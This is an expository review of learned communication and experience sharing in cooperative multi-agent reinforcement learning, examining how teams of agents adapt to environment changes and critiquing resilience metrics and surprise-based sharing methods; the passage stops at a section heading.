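# Learned communication and adaptation to distribution shift in cooperative reinforcement learning

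## What a team can share, what can change, and how adaptation is measured

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several decision-making programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to do a task together. An agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, a number that rises when the task goes well. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the reward. Most of these agents observe only part of the information relevant to the task, so many researchers give them a channel for sending each other messages. In learned communication, training rather than a designer shapes the team's protocol, which is the mapping from the sender's knowledge to the message and from the message to the receiver's action.

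*Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026) reviewed 29 publications and concluded that teams in which every agent can message every other agent consistently outperform teams without messages. Far fewer experiments address whether this advantage persists when the environment changes after training.

### Two robots in a warehouse

In *Communicating Unexpectedness for Out-of-Distribution Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained two robots in a simulated warehouse. The warehouse is a grid of tiles, many of which hold shelves, and four of the shelves have been requested. A robot earns a reward for carrying a requested shelf to a goal tile and an equal reward for putting it back. Each robot observes only the three-by-three square of tiles around it, its own position and heading, and whether it is carrying a shelf. A robot therefore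 can't see an obstacle in a distant aisle until it gets there, even if its partner ran into the same obstacle a moment ago.

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it by a set of agents, a set of states, sets of actions and observations for each agent, and three functions. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the agents take the joint action a. The reward function R(s, a) gives the whole team a single reward. The observation function O(a, s′, o) gives the probability of the joint observation o, which consists of each agent's local observation. The team aims for a high expected return, where the return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, usually discounted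 so that later rewards count for less.

A policy in this model maps an agent's own history of observations and actions to its next action. The history matters because things the agent has observed can go out of view. For example, a robot that passed an obstacle ten steps ago no longer sees it but can still avoid it if it remembers. Amato notes that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with a memory.

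Splitting the observations among agents also makes the problem much harder to solve. If one controller received every observation and chose every action, the worst-case computation needed to find the best policy would grow roughly exponentially. For a Dec-POMDP, it grows doubly exponentially, according to Amato's summary of the complexity results. Free and instant sharing of observations would therefore turn the team's task into an easier kind of problem. But this only helps in solving a given environment, and a policy that is excellent there may still fail in another.

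(The warehouse fits the model a little loosely. The robot that delivers a shelf receives 0.5 and its partner 0.125, whereas a Dec-POMDP gives all agents the same reward. Lee and colleagues made the change to simplify the question of which robot deserved the credit.)

At each step every agent picks a message, and at the next step each agent receives all of these messages appended to its local observation. A message is a string of numbers, useless to a receiver whose policy has not learned to act on it. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) traces the approach to three early systems that differ in how they determine a message's content. In RIAL, an agent learns from reward which message to send, much as it learns which action to take. DIAL passes the training signal from the receiver's network back into the sender's, which directly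 adjusts the sender's network toward messages that would have served the receiver better. CommNet gives each agent the average of the other agents' internal network activations.

### Four kinds of sharing

Teammates can share more than messages. The four things they can share that matter for adaptation differ in who receives them and when.

| What the team shares | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
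| All agents' observations, through a centralised critic | The critic, which takes no part in acting | During training only |
| All agents' observations, at execution | Every acting policy | At each step while the team works |
| Learned messages | The other agents' policies, as part of their next observation | At each step while the team works |
| Experience: records of what followed an action | The other agents' learning algorithms | Whenever the team is still learning |

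A critic estimates future reward, and the learning algorithm uses these estimates to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than usual. A centralised critic bases its estimates on what all the agents see. Amato stresses that such a critic still evaluates decentralised policies, since those are what the team will use. The critic is no longer used once training ends, and each warehouse robot then acts only on the nine tiles it observes and its memory. If the robots instead shared observations during execution, each robot's policy would take in both robots' surroundings at every step and could not work properly without them.

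Authors often conflate what a team shares during training with what it shares while acting. Lee and colleagues compared their robots with a team trained with MAPPO, a widely used algorithm with a centralised critic, and drew a conclusion from the result about "sharing all agents' observations". By their own description, MAPPO has access to all agents' observations during training, but the comparison included no policies that could see everything while acting.

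The word "communication" is also ambiguous, since it can mean sending messages or sharing experience. *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent RL* (Shraga, Azran et al., 2025) compares "communication protocols" of both kinds. In some, an agent broadcasts a symbol, which becomes part of the other agents' next observation. In others, it broadcasts transitions, each recording a state, an action, the reward and the next state. These go into the other agents' replay buffers, which store past experience for the learning algorithm to sample. Suppose a warehouse robot finds an aisle blocked. If it sends a symbol, its partner can turn away from the aisle one step later, provided it learned to use the symbol in training. If it sends a transition, the partner's behavior doesn't change at first. The record of the failed move sits in the partner's buffer and changes its policy gradually,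 over many updates, or has no effect if the policy is frozen.

The field's usual vocabulary doesn't distinguish the four either. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) sorts methods by whether agents need information from each other to update their policies and whether they need outside information to act. The most common combination is centralised training with decentralised execution. Amato lists the fact that it requires no communication during execution as one of its strengths. Yet DIAL, as Wittner describes it, trains centrally with continuous messages and then has the agents exchange discrete ones while they act. When such a system beats a non-communicating team, a reader has to check whether that team also trained centrally. If it did not, part of the advantage may come from centralised training rather than from the messages.

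A message differs from a shared observation partly because it may be too short to carry everything the sender observes. Some of the warehouse robots send ten bits per step, which can distinguish 1,024 situations, but a robot's position, heading and surroundings can combine in more ways than that. These robots have to leave something out, and they learn what to send under the conditions of the training environment.

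### What can change

*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) describes changing environments as a family of Dec-POMDPs. An index y, fixed for each episode and outside the team's control, picks one member of the family. All members have the same possible states, actions and observations, but they may differ in their transitions, rewards and distribution of starting states. The team trains on one set of values of y and then faces another, which may include values it has never seen. In the warehouse, a transition change could be a new wall across an aisle, a reward change could be a new goal tile, and a starting-state change could be a different shelf layout.

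Observations can change too. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists the observation mechanism as a separate source of shift, alongside transitions, rewards, starting states and the mechanism that carries out the chosen action. A faulty sensor that reports shelves one tile to the left would be such a shift. So, arguably, would a radio link that starts to drop messages, since messages arrive as part of the observation. None of the studies selected for review in the paper tested a change in the observation mechanism. The paper also reports, from published benchmarks and its own gridworld experiments, that the ranking of methods varies with the component that changes, so a team's success with new walls doesn't show that it can cope with new rewards.

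The categories are less clear in practice. Shraga and colleagues point out that a blocked path can count as either a transition change or a different starting state, and that moving a gold deposit in a mining game counts as two reward changes, one at the old site and one at the new. Convenience also influences what researchers test. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues catalogued 55 environments for testing single agents under changed conditions in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021): 42 could vary the state, 29 the observations, 20 the rewards and only 19 the dynamics. Their explanation is that rearranging objects or altering their appearance takes less engineering than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

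Whether a change is a distribution shift depends on what the team encountered in training. Lee and colleagues moved three obstacles to random positions every thousand steps during training, so an obstacle in a new position is part of the training distribution, and robots that drive around it have generalised only in a weak sense. Extra goal tiles are a shift because they never appeared in training.

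Extra goal tiles also make the work easier, because they shorten the trips. Lee and colleagues call this change Goal-Shift and regard it as beneficial. Their other change, Shelf-Shift, moves the shelves towards the walls, where neighbouring shelves block some of them in. A team that keeps up its deliveries under Shelf-Shift has coped with a harder task, but steady deliveries under Goal-Shift may only mean that the team isn't using the new tiles.

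Kim and colleagues trained teams with MAPPO and with QMIX, another standard algorithm, in SMAX, a simulated battle game. Teams trained against a single opponent strategy won almost every game against it, but their win rate fell sharply against modified strategies. Teams trained on several regimes won about 60% of their games on those regimes and roughly 20% on unseen ones. Adding a network to infer the current regime from recent history narrowed this gap only slightly.

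### Testing with and without further learning

A zero-shot test freezes the team's policies and runs them in the changed environment. Under Kirk and colleagues' strict definition, the team may not train in that environment or have any data from it beforehand. A frozen policy can still adjust within an episode if it has a memory. For example, a robot that meets a wall and avoids that aisle for the rest of the episode has adapted in a useful sense, although its network's parameters have not changed.

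In a test of few-shot adaptation, the team trains briefly in the new environment before its performance is measured. Lee and colleagues trained their robots for ten million steps, then let them learn from ten batches of episodes in a changed warehouse. Shraga and colleagues used a looser test, in which they changed the environment in the middle of a long training run and compared the team's average return before and after the change.

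Which kinds of sharing can help depends on whether the test is zero-shot or few-shot. Sharing experience during a zero-shot test cannot raise the score, because the agents are not learning. Learned messages can raise it if the protocol still works in the new environment. A centralised critic affects a zero-shot score only through the policies it helped to train. In a few-shot test, it again needs all the agents' observations, now from the changed environment. Lee and colleagues assume that a deployed team will not have those observations, so their method trains without them.

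A single score taken after further learning also combines how far a team's performance fell with how fast it recovered. Suppose one team drops from 10 points to 2 and recovers to 9, while another drops from 10 to 6 and stays there. The second team does better on a zero-shot test, but which team does better on a few-shot test depends on when the experimenter measures the score. Wibowo and colleagues therefore report the immediate impact separately and calculate an adaptation score from performance before and after the shift, performance at the end, recovery time and the amount regained. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) similarly separates a group's ability to absorb a loss from its ability to recover, and *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) combines the two into a score that equals 1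 when the group matches an undisturbed baseline.

### Group resilience, and what a ratio hides

The measure closest to the question of messages and change is the group resilience of Shraga and colleagues. Let U(M) be the discounted return that a team collects in its original environment M. Let δ(M, M′) be a distance between M and a changed environment M′, and let K be a limit on that distance. The team is C_K-resilient relative to its origin if

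U(M′) ≥ C_K · U(M) for every changed environment M′ with δ(M, M′) ≤ K.

With C_K = 0.6, the team keeps at least 60% of its original return after any change within K. The user chooses the class of environments that M′ can come from. An earlier version of the work, *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI* (Keren, Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2022), gives the example of a taxi manager who cares only about random road blockages.

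A guarantee over every M′ is often too much to ask, so there is a version in expectation. It takes a probability distribution Ψ over changed environments and requires only that the average return be high enough:

E[U(M′)] ≥ C_K · U(M), with M′ drawn from Ψ among the environments within distance K.

The two versions can give very different values of C_K. Suppose a team earns 10 in its original warehouse, and four equally likely changes leave it with 8, 8, 8 and 0. In expectation it is resilient with C_K = 0.6. Under the strict definition its highest possible C_K is zero, because one of the four changes reduces its return to zero. Shraga and colleagues estimate the version in expectation, dividing the average return over sampled changes by the original return, so their published C_K values are averages and do not guarantee performance under any particular change.

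The distance measure also needs to be chosen with care. A simple one counts the elementary changes that turn M into M′, each affecting a single transition, a single reward or the starting state. Keren and colleagues concede that this can place very different environments close together, since changing one reward from positive to negative may change which behaviour is best. Their experiments used a measure that adds up the differences between the rewards and transitions of corresponding states. Even with this measure, a warehouse with a wall across the only route to the goal and one with a wall in an unused corner may be at similar distances from the original, although the wall in the corner would hardly affect the robots.

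C_K measures retention, which is performance after the change divided by performance before it. Suppose team A falls from 10 points to 6 and team B from 20 to 10. Team A has retained 0.6 of its performance and team B 0.5, so A is more resilient by this measure. But B still earns 10 points in the changed environment and A earns 6, so B is the better choice for working there. A's smaller drop does count in its favor. Kirk and colleagues observe that a small gap between training and test performance gives some assurance that a policy will behave in a new setting as it did in the old one, but they recommend judging by test performance, with the gap as a supplement.

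A ratio can also make a team that achieves very little look resilient. Shraga and colleagues warn that a policy of doing nothing could score as highly resilient, because a team that never moves gets the same return in every warehouse. The difference between training and test scores has the same weakness, since a random policy is likely to show a gap of zero, as Kirk and colleagues note. Keren and colleagues suggest reading resilience together with the team's actual return, or normalising it against a baseline. The inequality also assumes positive returns. With C_K = 0.5, a team that starts at −50 would have to improve to −25 to count as resilient.

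One possible baseline is the best return any team could achieve in each environment. Shraga and colleagues define a version of resilience that first divides U by this optimum, which corrects for changes that make the task harder or easier. Suppose the optimum in team A's environment falls from 20 to 12 and A's return falls from 10 to 6. A earns half of the optimum both before and after the change, so its loss of four points reflects a harder warehouse. If the optimum instead rises from 20 to 30 while a team's return stays at 10, plain retention is 1.0, although the team has fallen from half of the optimum to a third. The optimum is seldom known in practice, and Shraga and colleagues consider the unnormalised version sufficient for comparing groups that undergo the same change.

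Comparisons between teams with and without messages can therefore be misread, because messages can improve a team's performance after a change without increasing the share of its performance that it keeps. Suppose a team without messages falls from 10 to 6 and a team with messages falls from 15 to 9. Messages add five points before the change and three after it, but both teams retain 0.6 of their original performance.

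## Sharing surprising experience while the team keeps learning

If a team keeps learning after a change, its agents can train on what one of them discovers, which a frozen team can't do. *Promoting Resilience in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Confusion-Based Communication* (Abu, Rosenschein and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of several taxis that work for one operator. One taxi turns into a street it uses regularly and finds the way blocked. It broadcasts its position, its passenger, the move it attempted, the reward it expected and the much lower reward it received. The other taxis can then learn that the street is closed without driving there.

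Agents that receive a broadcast may take a while to learn from it. The broadcast goes into each receiver's replay buffer alongside older records, including many of successful trips down the same street. In one set of experiments in *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren, 2023), each buffer could hold 120,000 transitions, and each update drew 32 of them. With uniform sampling, an agent would draw a given new record from a full buffer about once in 3,750 updates. The agents instead used prioritised experience replay, which favours transitions that the agent predicted badly. At the paper's settings, a transition with ten times the typical error is drawn about four times as often.

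A symbol that the other taxis already understood would redirect them sooner than a shared transition would, but a transition needs no agreed meaning because it is already in a format the receiver's learning algorithm can use.

### Scoring surprise

Abu and colleagues choose what to broadcast with a score that they first called confusion and later misalignment (the word has no connection here with AI alignment). The score relies on the agent's Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy π afterwards. When the agent moves from s to s′, it estimates what the step should have paid:

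r̂ ≈ Q(s, a) − Q(s′, π(s′))

It then compares this estimate with the reward r that it received:

J = |r − r̂| / r

Suppose a taxi's expected total reward is 15 from its present position and 16 from the next one along its route. The expected reward for moving forward, r̂, is then −1. Each step normally gives a reward of −1, so an uneventful move has a mismatch of zero. If a new wall stops the taxi, its expected total stays at 15, so r̂ is 0. The actual reward r is the −10 penalty for hitting the wall, so the mismatch is 10.

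The printed formula fails here because dividing the mismatch by a reward of −10 gives a score of −1. The broadcast rule picks the transitions with the highest scores, so, read literally, it would rank the blocked street below an uneventful move. The score is also undefined when the reward is zero, as it probably is for most steps in two of the three test environments, where agents earn reward by picking apples. The experiments' code presumably handles both cases, for example by dividing by the absolute reward plus a small constant, but the definition includes no such fix.

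Rearranging the numerator gives |r + Q(s′, π(s′)) − Q(s, a)|. This is almost the temporal-difference error, or TD-error, which many reinforcement-learning algorithms already compute in order to update Q:

TD-error = |r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)|, with the maximum taken over the next action a′

For an agent that always picks the action with the highest Q, the two expressions differ only in the discount factor γ. Without γ, even an agent with a perfect Q-function would misjudge each step by (1 − γ) times the value of the next state, an error of 1 if γ is 0.99 and the next state is worth 100. Dividing by r also ranks surprises higher on steps with small rewards. A mismatch of 5 scores 5 when the reward is 1 but only 0.05 when the reward is 100.

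### The protocols

Shraga and colleagues compared a team that does not communicate with four kinds of team that do. Under the mandatory protocol, each agent broadcasts its most misaligned transitions at every step, up to a fixed number. The designer sets the format of this shared experience in advance.

In the two emergent protocols, agents broadcast symbols whose meaning develops in training. Each agent has one policy for acting, trained on the environment's reward, and another for choosing symbols. Under the self-centric protocol, an agent trains its symbol policy toward the symbol that would have minimised its own misalignment one step earlier. Under the group-centric protocol (called global-centric in later versions), agents observe one another's misalignment at every step. Each agent also trains a model to predict the others' average misalignment from its observation and the messages,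 and earns a reward for symbols that would have lowered that average.

A symbol is meant to lower the receivers' misalignment by helping them anticipate what will happen. If a symbol regularly accompanies a closed street, a receiver can lower its estimate of the value of driving there before it arrives. But misalignment can be low even when performance is poor. A symbol that led every taxi to park would also make surprises rare, and only the reward for driving passengers discourages this.

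Agents using the fourth protocol, social influence, choose the messages that will most affect what the others do next. Shraga and colleagues took this protocol from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. It is a useful comparison because its training objective has no term for surprise or for changes in the environment.

None of the four teams used reward-driven messages, which agents learn only from the messages' effect on task reward. The study's results therefore don't apply directly to systems such as RIAL and DIAL.

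### Results after a change

In Cleanup, seven agents earn reward by picking apples, which grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. In Harvest, apples regrow faster where other apples are nearby, so a group that strips an area loses its future crop. In Multi-Taxi, two or three taxis carry passengers around a grid of 5×5 to 8×8 cells. All three environments reward agents individually, unlike a Dec-POMDP, where agents share one reward. Cleanup and Harvest are also social dilemmas, where an agent can gain by leaving others to clean the river or limit their picking.

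Shraga and colleagues changed the environment by adding walls, moving the river or the starting positions, and reallocating apples and passengers. They applied random elementary changes until the total distance from the original environment reached a bound K of 50, 150 or 200. The agents kept learning throughout. Each experiment had eight runs. In the 2022 version, Keren and colleagues introduced the change at 100,000 episodes, once the agents were performing reasonably well.

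The table gives average retention for the smallest and largest changes, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Protocol | Cleanup, K = 50 | Cleanup, K = 200 | Harvest, K = 50 | Harvest, K = 200 | Multi-Taxi, K = 50 | Multi-Taxi, K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0.62 (0.25) | 0.06 (0.05) | 0.64 (0.15) | 0.25 (0.12) | 0.67 (0.14) | 0.27 (0.17) |
| Social influence | 0.78 (0.17) | 0.25 (0.13) | 0.77 (0.13) | 0.36 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.10) | 0.38 (0.13) |
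| Mandatory broadcast | 0.69 (0.19) | 0.21 (0.17) | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.38 (0.13) | 0.70 (0.11) | 0.35 (0.13) |
| Emergent, group-centric | 0.77 (0.16) | 0.27 (0.08) | 0.81 (0.11) | 0.36 (0.12) | 0.74 (0.10) | 0.34 (0.14) |
| Emergent, self-centric | 0.64 (0.21) | 0.15 (0.14) | 0.74 (0.14) | 0.33 (0.12) | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.38 (0.15) |

The clearest result is in Cleanup at K = 200, where the group-centric team retained 0.27 of its performance and the non-communicating team 0.06. If the standard deviations describe the spread across the eight runs, this gap is about six times its standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance. The results in Multi-Taxi are much less clear. At K = 50, the communicating teams retained between 0.67 and 0.74, against 0.67 for the non-communicating team. The largest gap is only slightly more than one standard error at K = 50 and about one and a half at K = 200.

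Shraga and colleagues conclude that all the collaborative approaches were more resilient than no communication. Across three environments, three sizes of change and four protocols, the communicating team did better in 35 of 36 comparisons and tied in the other, the one with self-centric taxis at K = 50. The pattern is consistent, but the comparisons aren't independent, because all four protocols in an environment are compared with the same control group. An unlucky set of control runs would make all four look good.

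They also report that communication helped more when the change was larger, increasing resilience in Cleanup by 3% at K = 50 and by 180% at K = 200. Much of that growth comes from dividing by the control's very low retention. The group-centric team's lead in Cleanup was 15 percentage points at K = 50, 22 at K = 150 and 21 at K = 200. In Harvest, the lead fell from 17 points at the smallest change to 11 at the largest.

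The benefits of cooperation may shrink as changes grow. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that policies tuned for cooperation in ideal simulations often fail under real-world uncertainty. They also found that optimising cooperation improved robustness and resilience under mild uncertainty, but that this link weakened as disturbances intensified. Their work concerns cooperative training in general rather than messages, so it doesn't directly contradict the Cleanup result.

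In Cleanup, the returns are stronger evidence than the ratios. Before the change, the group-centric team earned 11.41 on average and the control earned 3.56. Multiplying these by retention at K = 200 gives roughly 3.1 and 0.2, so after the largest changes the group-centric team still earned nearly as much as the control had before the change.

In Multi-Taxi, the ranking depends on whether teams are ranked by the share of return they retained or by the return itself. At K = 200, the self-centric team retained 0.38 of its return of 140 from before the change, or about 53, while the mandatory team retained 0.35 of 221, or about 77. Keren and colleagues wrote that collaborating groups earned more before the change in all domains, but the self-centric taxis earned slightly less than the control (140.15 against 141.35).

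The 2025 version repeats the 2022 results for these three environments to the last digit but describes the algorithms differently. In 2022, Keren and colleagues wrote that the agents learned with A3C, an algorithm that trains a policy together with a critic. The 2025 version lists A3C for Cleanup and Harvest but a deep Q-network (DQN) for the taxis. Since the numbers are the same, the change is more likely a corrected description than a new set of runs.

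Shraga and colleagues added an experiment in Coop-Mining, where five miners can dig iron alone but need a partner to dig gold. New walls appear in the mine, and the miners share their transitions with the highest TD-error. Shraga and colleagues again report higher resilience with communication than without it, but present the results only as graphs.

### What differed besides the messages

The mandatory protocol gives agents more training data. In Cleanup, each agent receives transitions from six teammates as well as its own, while an agent in the control group learns only from its own. No control group received the same number of randomly chosen transitions, so the effect of surprising data can't be separated from the effect of more data.

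It is also unclear how the agents in Cleanup and Harvest used the broadcasts. Standard A3C discards experience after learning from it, so it has no replay buffer to hold the broadcasts. It also assumes that its data come from the agent's current policy, which isn't true of a teammate's transitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe an earlier method for sharing experience, SEAC, that corrects for this mismatch by reweighting other agents' data. Shraga and colleagues mention no such correction in their account of the mandatory protocol.

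The emergent protocols add an input and an output to each agent's network, along with a training objective for the new output. A group-centric agent also learns a model that predicts its teammates' misalignment. In the design that Keren and colleagues describe, one network produces the action and the symbol through separate outputs, so training the symbol output can alter the internal features that the action output relies on. This might improve the agent's behaviour even if the receivers ignored every symbol. Group-centric agents also observe their teammates' misalignment directly, so information reaches them outside the symbol channel.

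Social influence, whose message objective is unrelated to surprise, provides the best available check on whether sharing surprise is what helps. At K = 200 its retention was close to the group-centric protocol's in Cleanup (0.25 against 0.27), equal in Harvest (0.36 each) and slightly higher in Multi-Taxi (0.38 against 0.34). Communication may help whatever its objective, or the extra training signal may help. The messages may also have made it easier to cooperate in the two social dilemmas, and a cooperating group may recover better.

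Two further tests would help separate these explanations. The experimenters could train a group-centric team as before but shuffle the symbols before they reach the receivers, so that the team keeps the larger network and the additional objective but loses the information in the messages. They could also train a team with working messages and disconnect the channel when the change occurs. If that team recovered just as well, the benefit would have come from how communication shaped its earlier training.

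### Selecting experiences in an unchanged environment

Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the missing controls on data, but in environments that did not change. In their method, SUPER (Selective Multi-Agent Prioritized Experience Relay), each agent learns separately with a DQN variant. After collecting a batch of experience, an agent relays the transitions whose TD-error ranks in the top fraction (usually a tenth) of its last 1,500. The receivers add these transitions to their own buffers and continue learning as usual.

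In the Pursuit test, eight agents chase 30 randomly moving targets, and at least two agents must surround a target to capture it. After 800,000 steps, agents that shared nothing earned 181.4 and agents using SUPER earned 454.5, with standard deviations of 4.1 and 5.9. In another test, a team battle game, part of the benefit was faster learning. SUPER led by 5.5 to −19.0 at 150,000 steps, but by only about 17 to 9 at 300,000. A team needs to learn quickly after a change, when it has to replace behavior that no longer works.

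Neither sharing every transition nor sharing a small random selection significantly improved on sharing nothing in Pursuit or the battle game. In Pursuit, agents that shared every transition finished slightly below those that shared none. The best results came from sharing between 1% and 10% of transitions. The experiments are small, mostly with three runs each, but the gap in Pursuit is far larger than the spread between runs, so the choice of transitions mattered there.

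Full sharing can sometimes help, though. *Extending NGU to Multi-Agent RL* tested agents in a game of tag, using an exploration method that rewards them for reaching novel states. A single replay buffer shared by all agents gave the best performance and the most stable learning. How selective a team should be seems to depend on the task and the learning algorithm.

SUPER also assumes that what surprised the sender will be useful to the receiver. One of the methods in *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) makes the same assumption, because the sending agent has no access to the other agent's value estimates. In the taxi example, a report about the closed street is of little use to a driver who already knows about it, and may be of no use to one who never works in that part of town. The 2019 paper also describes a receiver that searches its own buffer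 for regions of the state space with few experiences and requests transitions from those regions.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues call the sender's error "merely a heuristic" and don't expect it to work when agents have entirely different roles. SUPER also requires agents to have the same possible observations and actions, because otherwise one agent couldn't use another's transitions. The researchers left using SUPER in new environments to future work, so the graphs from Coop-Mining are the main evidence on how it performs after a change.

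### Large errors without a change

TD-error measures how far a prediction was from the outcome. A changed environment can make it large, but so can randomness. Suppose a passenger tips either 0 or 10 with equal probability. The best prediction is 5, which is wrong by 5 on every trip, however much the taxi learns. A team that broadcasts experiences with large errors would keep broadcasting these tips.

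*Episodic Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2021) demonstrates a related problem in a gridworld with a region of noisy rewards. Agents that received a bonus for high TD-error tended to get stuck in that region and stayed there longer than agents with no bonus. Noise does less harm to agents that only share high-error transitions, because it doesn't draw them into a particular region. But sharing noisy transitions still uses bandwidth and fills the receivers' buffers with records they can learn nothing more from.

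Teammates also cause prediction errors. *Strangeness-driven Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that an agent can't easily predict its next local observation from its current observation and action, because the next observation also depends on what the other agents do. In Cleanup, a harvester may find fewer apples than it expected because a teammate has stopped cleaning the river. The harvester's error is large even though the map, the river and the growth rule haven't changed. A real change in the environment makes the problem worse, because every agent then starts to revise its policy, and errors can spread to places the change didn't affect.

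In *Novelty-Gated Experience Sharing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (ICLR website), Kota, Fan and colleagues describe a "familiarity paradox", in which TD-error stays high in states that agents visit often because teammates keep changing their policies. They tested a method that shares a transition only if its TD-error is high and the agent has rarely visited the state. This filter rejected as redundant up to 30% of the transitions that high error alone would have selected. The rejected transitions had 1.5 times the TD-error of the shared ones, so some of the largest errors came from familiar states.

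Removing these transitions did not improve the teams' performance, which was comparable to sharing by TD-error alone and varied more between runs. Kota and colleagues suggest that a strict filter sometimes discards transitions that agents need in order to coordinate. They present the method as a way to diagnose when TD-error selects too many familiar states, and report that its practical effect depends on the environment.

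Filtering by visit count would also be risky after the environment changes. In the taxi example, the taxi drives through the street regularly, so the street's visit count is high. When the street closes, the taxi's failed attempt to use it produces a large error in a familiar state, and the filter rejects such records. The other taxis would not receive the record unless the method reset its counts or registered the closure as a new state.

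Comparing an error with the agent's earlier errors in the same state might work better. The tips would produce an error of 5 on every trip, whereas the street would produce almost no error for a thousand trips and then a large one when it closed. This comparison would filter out constant noise but still detect the closure. It would not distinguish a closed street from one where a teammate had suddenly started to park, although the other taxis might benefit from the warning anyway.

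## Sending prediction errors as messages

Agents can also share surprising experience through messages that their teammates' policies receive at the next step, rather than through records in teammates' replay buffers. Lee and colleagues presented one such method, the Unexpectedness Encoding Scheme (UES), at an AAAI workshop in 2024. Each of their warehouse robots predicts its next observation, then broadcasts a compressed version of the difference between that prediction and what it observes.

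The misalignment score of Abu and colleagues measured surprise about reward. Lee and colleagues object that noisy rewards can distort such a score and that it leaves out long-term value. The second objection is only partly fair, because the score uses estimates of long-term value. Value plays no part in UES, so a wrong prediction about a tile counts the same whether or not the tile matters to any delivery.

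Predicting observations has a practical advantage in the warehouse, where rewards are rare but a robot can check its predicted observation at every step. The prediction error is also a vector, so it can convey which parts of the observation the robot mispredicted and by how much.

### From a prediction to a message

Let o(t) be what a robot observes at step t, a(t) its action, and p(t) the message its partner chooses at that step. A network called the forward model, f, predicts the robot's current observation:

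ô(t) = f(o(t−1), p(t−2), a(t−1))

The partner's message carries the index t−2 because messages take one step to arrive. The robot makes the prediction in hindsight, once it has o(t), and subtracts the actual observation:

x(t) = ô(t) − o(t)

Lee and colleagues call the vector x(t) the unexpectedness. An encoder then compresses it into the message:

m(t) = Enc(x(t)) = Enc(f(o(t−1), p(t−2), a(t−1)) − o(t))

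Two losses train these networks. The first is the length of the error vector, so reducing it makes the forward model more accurate:

L_pred = ‖ô(t) − o(t)‖₂

The second trains an autoencoder, which consists of the encoder and a decoder that tries to rebuild x(t) from the message:

L_enc = ‖Dec(Enc(x(t))) − x(t)‖₂

The second loss adjusts the encoder and decoder but not the forward model. Otherwise, training could push the forward model toward errors that are easy to compress.

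The message is much shorter than the observation. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the original version of this warehouse, where a robot's observation has 71 entries: eight about the robot itself and seven about each of the nine tiles. Lee and colleagues add information about obstacles. They pass the observations through a random linear projection and a rectifier, which sets negative values to zero, and calculate the prediction error on the resulting 64 numbers. The encoder reduces these to ten numbers, or to five when the robot also sends a reward-driven message.

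Neither loss depends on reward or on what the partner needs to know. With a single linear layer on each side, an autoencoder roughly keeps the patterns of error that vary most and drops the others. Many of the common patterns have nothing to do with a change in the warehouse. For example, the forward model can't predict which shelves will be requested in a row of tiles just coming into view, or which way the partner will turn. This is again the problem of noisy surprise. Pan, Liu and Wang (2025) warn in *Wonder Wins Ways* that curiosity signals often fail to distinguish randomness from real novelty. An encoder trained on such errors may have little room in its five or ten numbers for a rare error.

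### A blocked aisle, step by step

Suppose robot A is carrying a shelf up an aisle and an obstacle stands in row 6. From row 4, A sees only rows 3 to 5. It moves forward to row 5, and row 6 comes into view. The whole warehouse contains only three obstacles, so the forward model has learned to expect a free tile. Without the projection, and with only four of the entries, the calculation looks like this:

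| | Robot's row | Carrying a shelf | Obstacle in the tile ahead | Shelf to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Observed | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The encoder turns the last line into a message, and robot B receives it one step later. If B's policy has learned to respond to such messages, B can change its route before it sees the obstacle.

But B may not know which route to avoid. The forward model correctly predicted that A would be in row 5, so A's position cancels out in the subtraction. The message can convey that A has met an obstacle but not where. (In the real system, the rectifier makes the difference depend partly on the original values, so some trace of A's position may survive.)

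The error also lasts only one step. When A turns around at the next step, the obstacle is already part of its previous observation, so the forward model predicts it correctly and the error returns to about zero. B therefore has to remember the warning, which its policy can do because it contains a gated recurrent unit, a network layer that carries information from one step to the next.

The forward model has no such memory. If A returns to the aisle twenty steps later, the obstacle causes the same error again and B gets a second warning. A's forward model does receive B's messages, so a warning from B could in principle improve its predictions, but only for the step after the warning arrives.

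UES may miss a new goal tile. According to Lee and colleagues, a robot observes whether each nearby tile holds an obstacle, a shelf (and whether it is requested), or another robot (and which way it faces). The other entries describe the robot itself or indicate whether it is on a tile where it can't put a shelf down. No entry marks a goal, so the forward model could detect a new one only through side effects, for example if a carried shelf stopped counting as requested when it arrived. A surprise score based on reward would register the new goal as soon as a robot carried a requested shelf onto it.

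### Adding a reward-driven message

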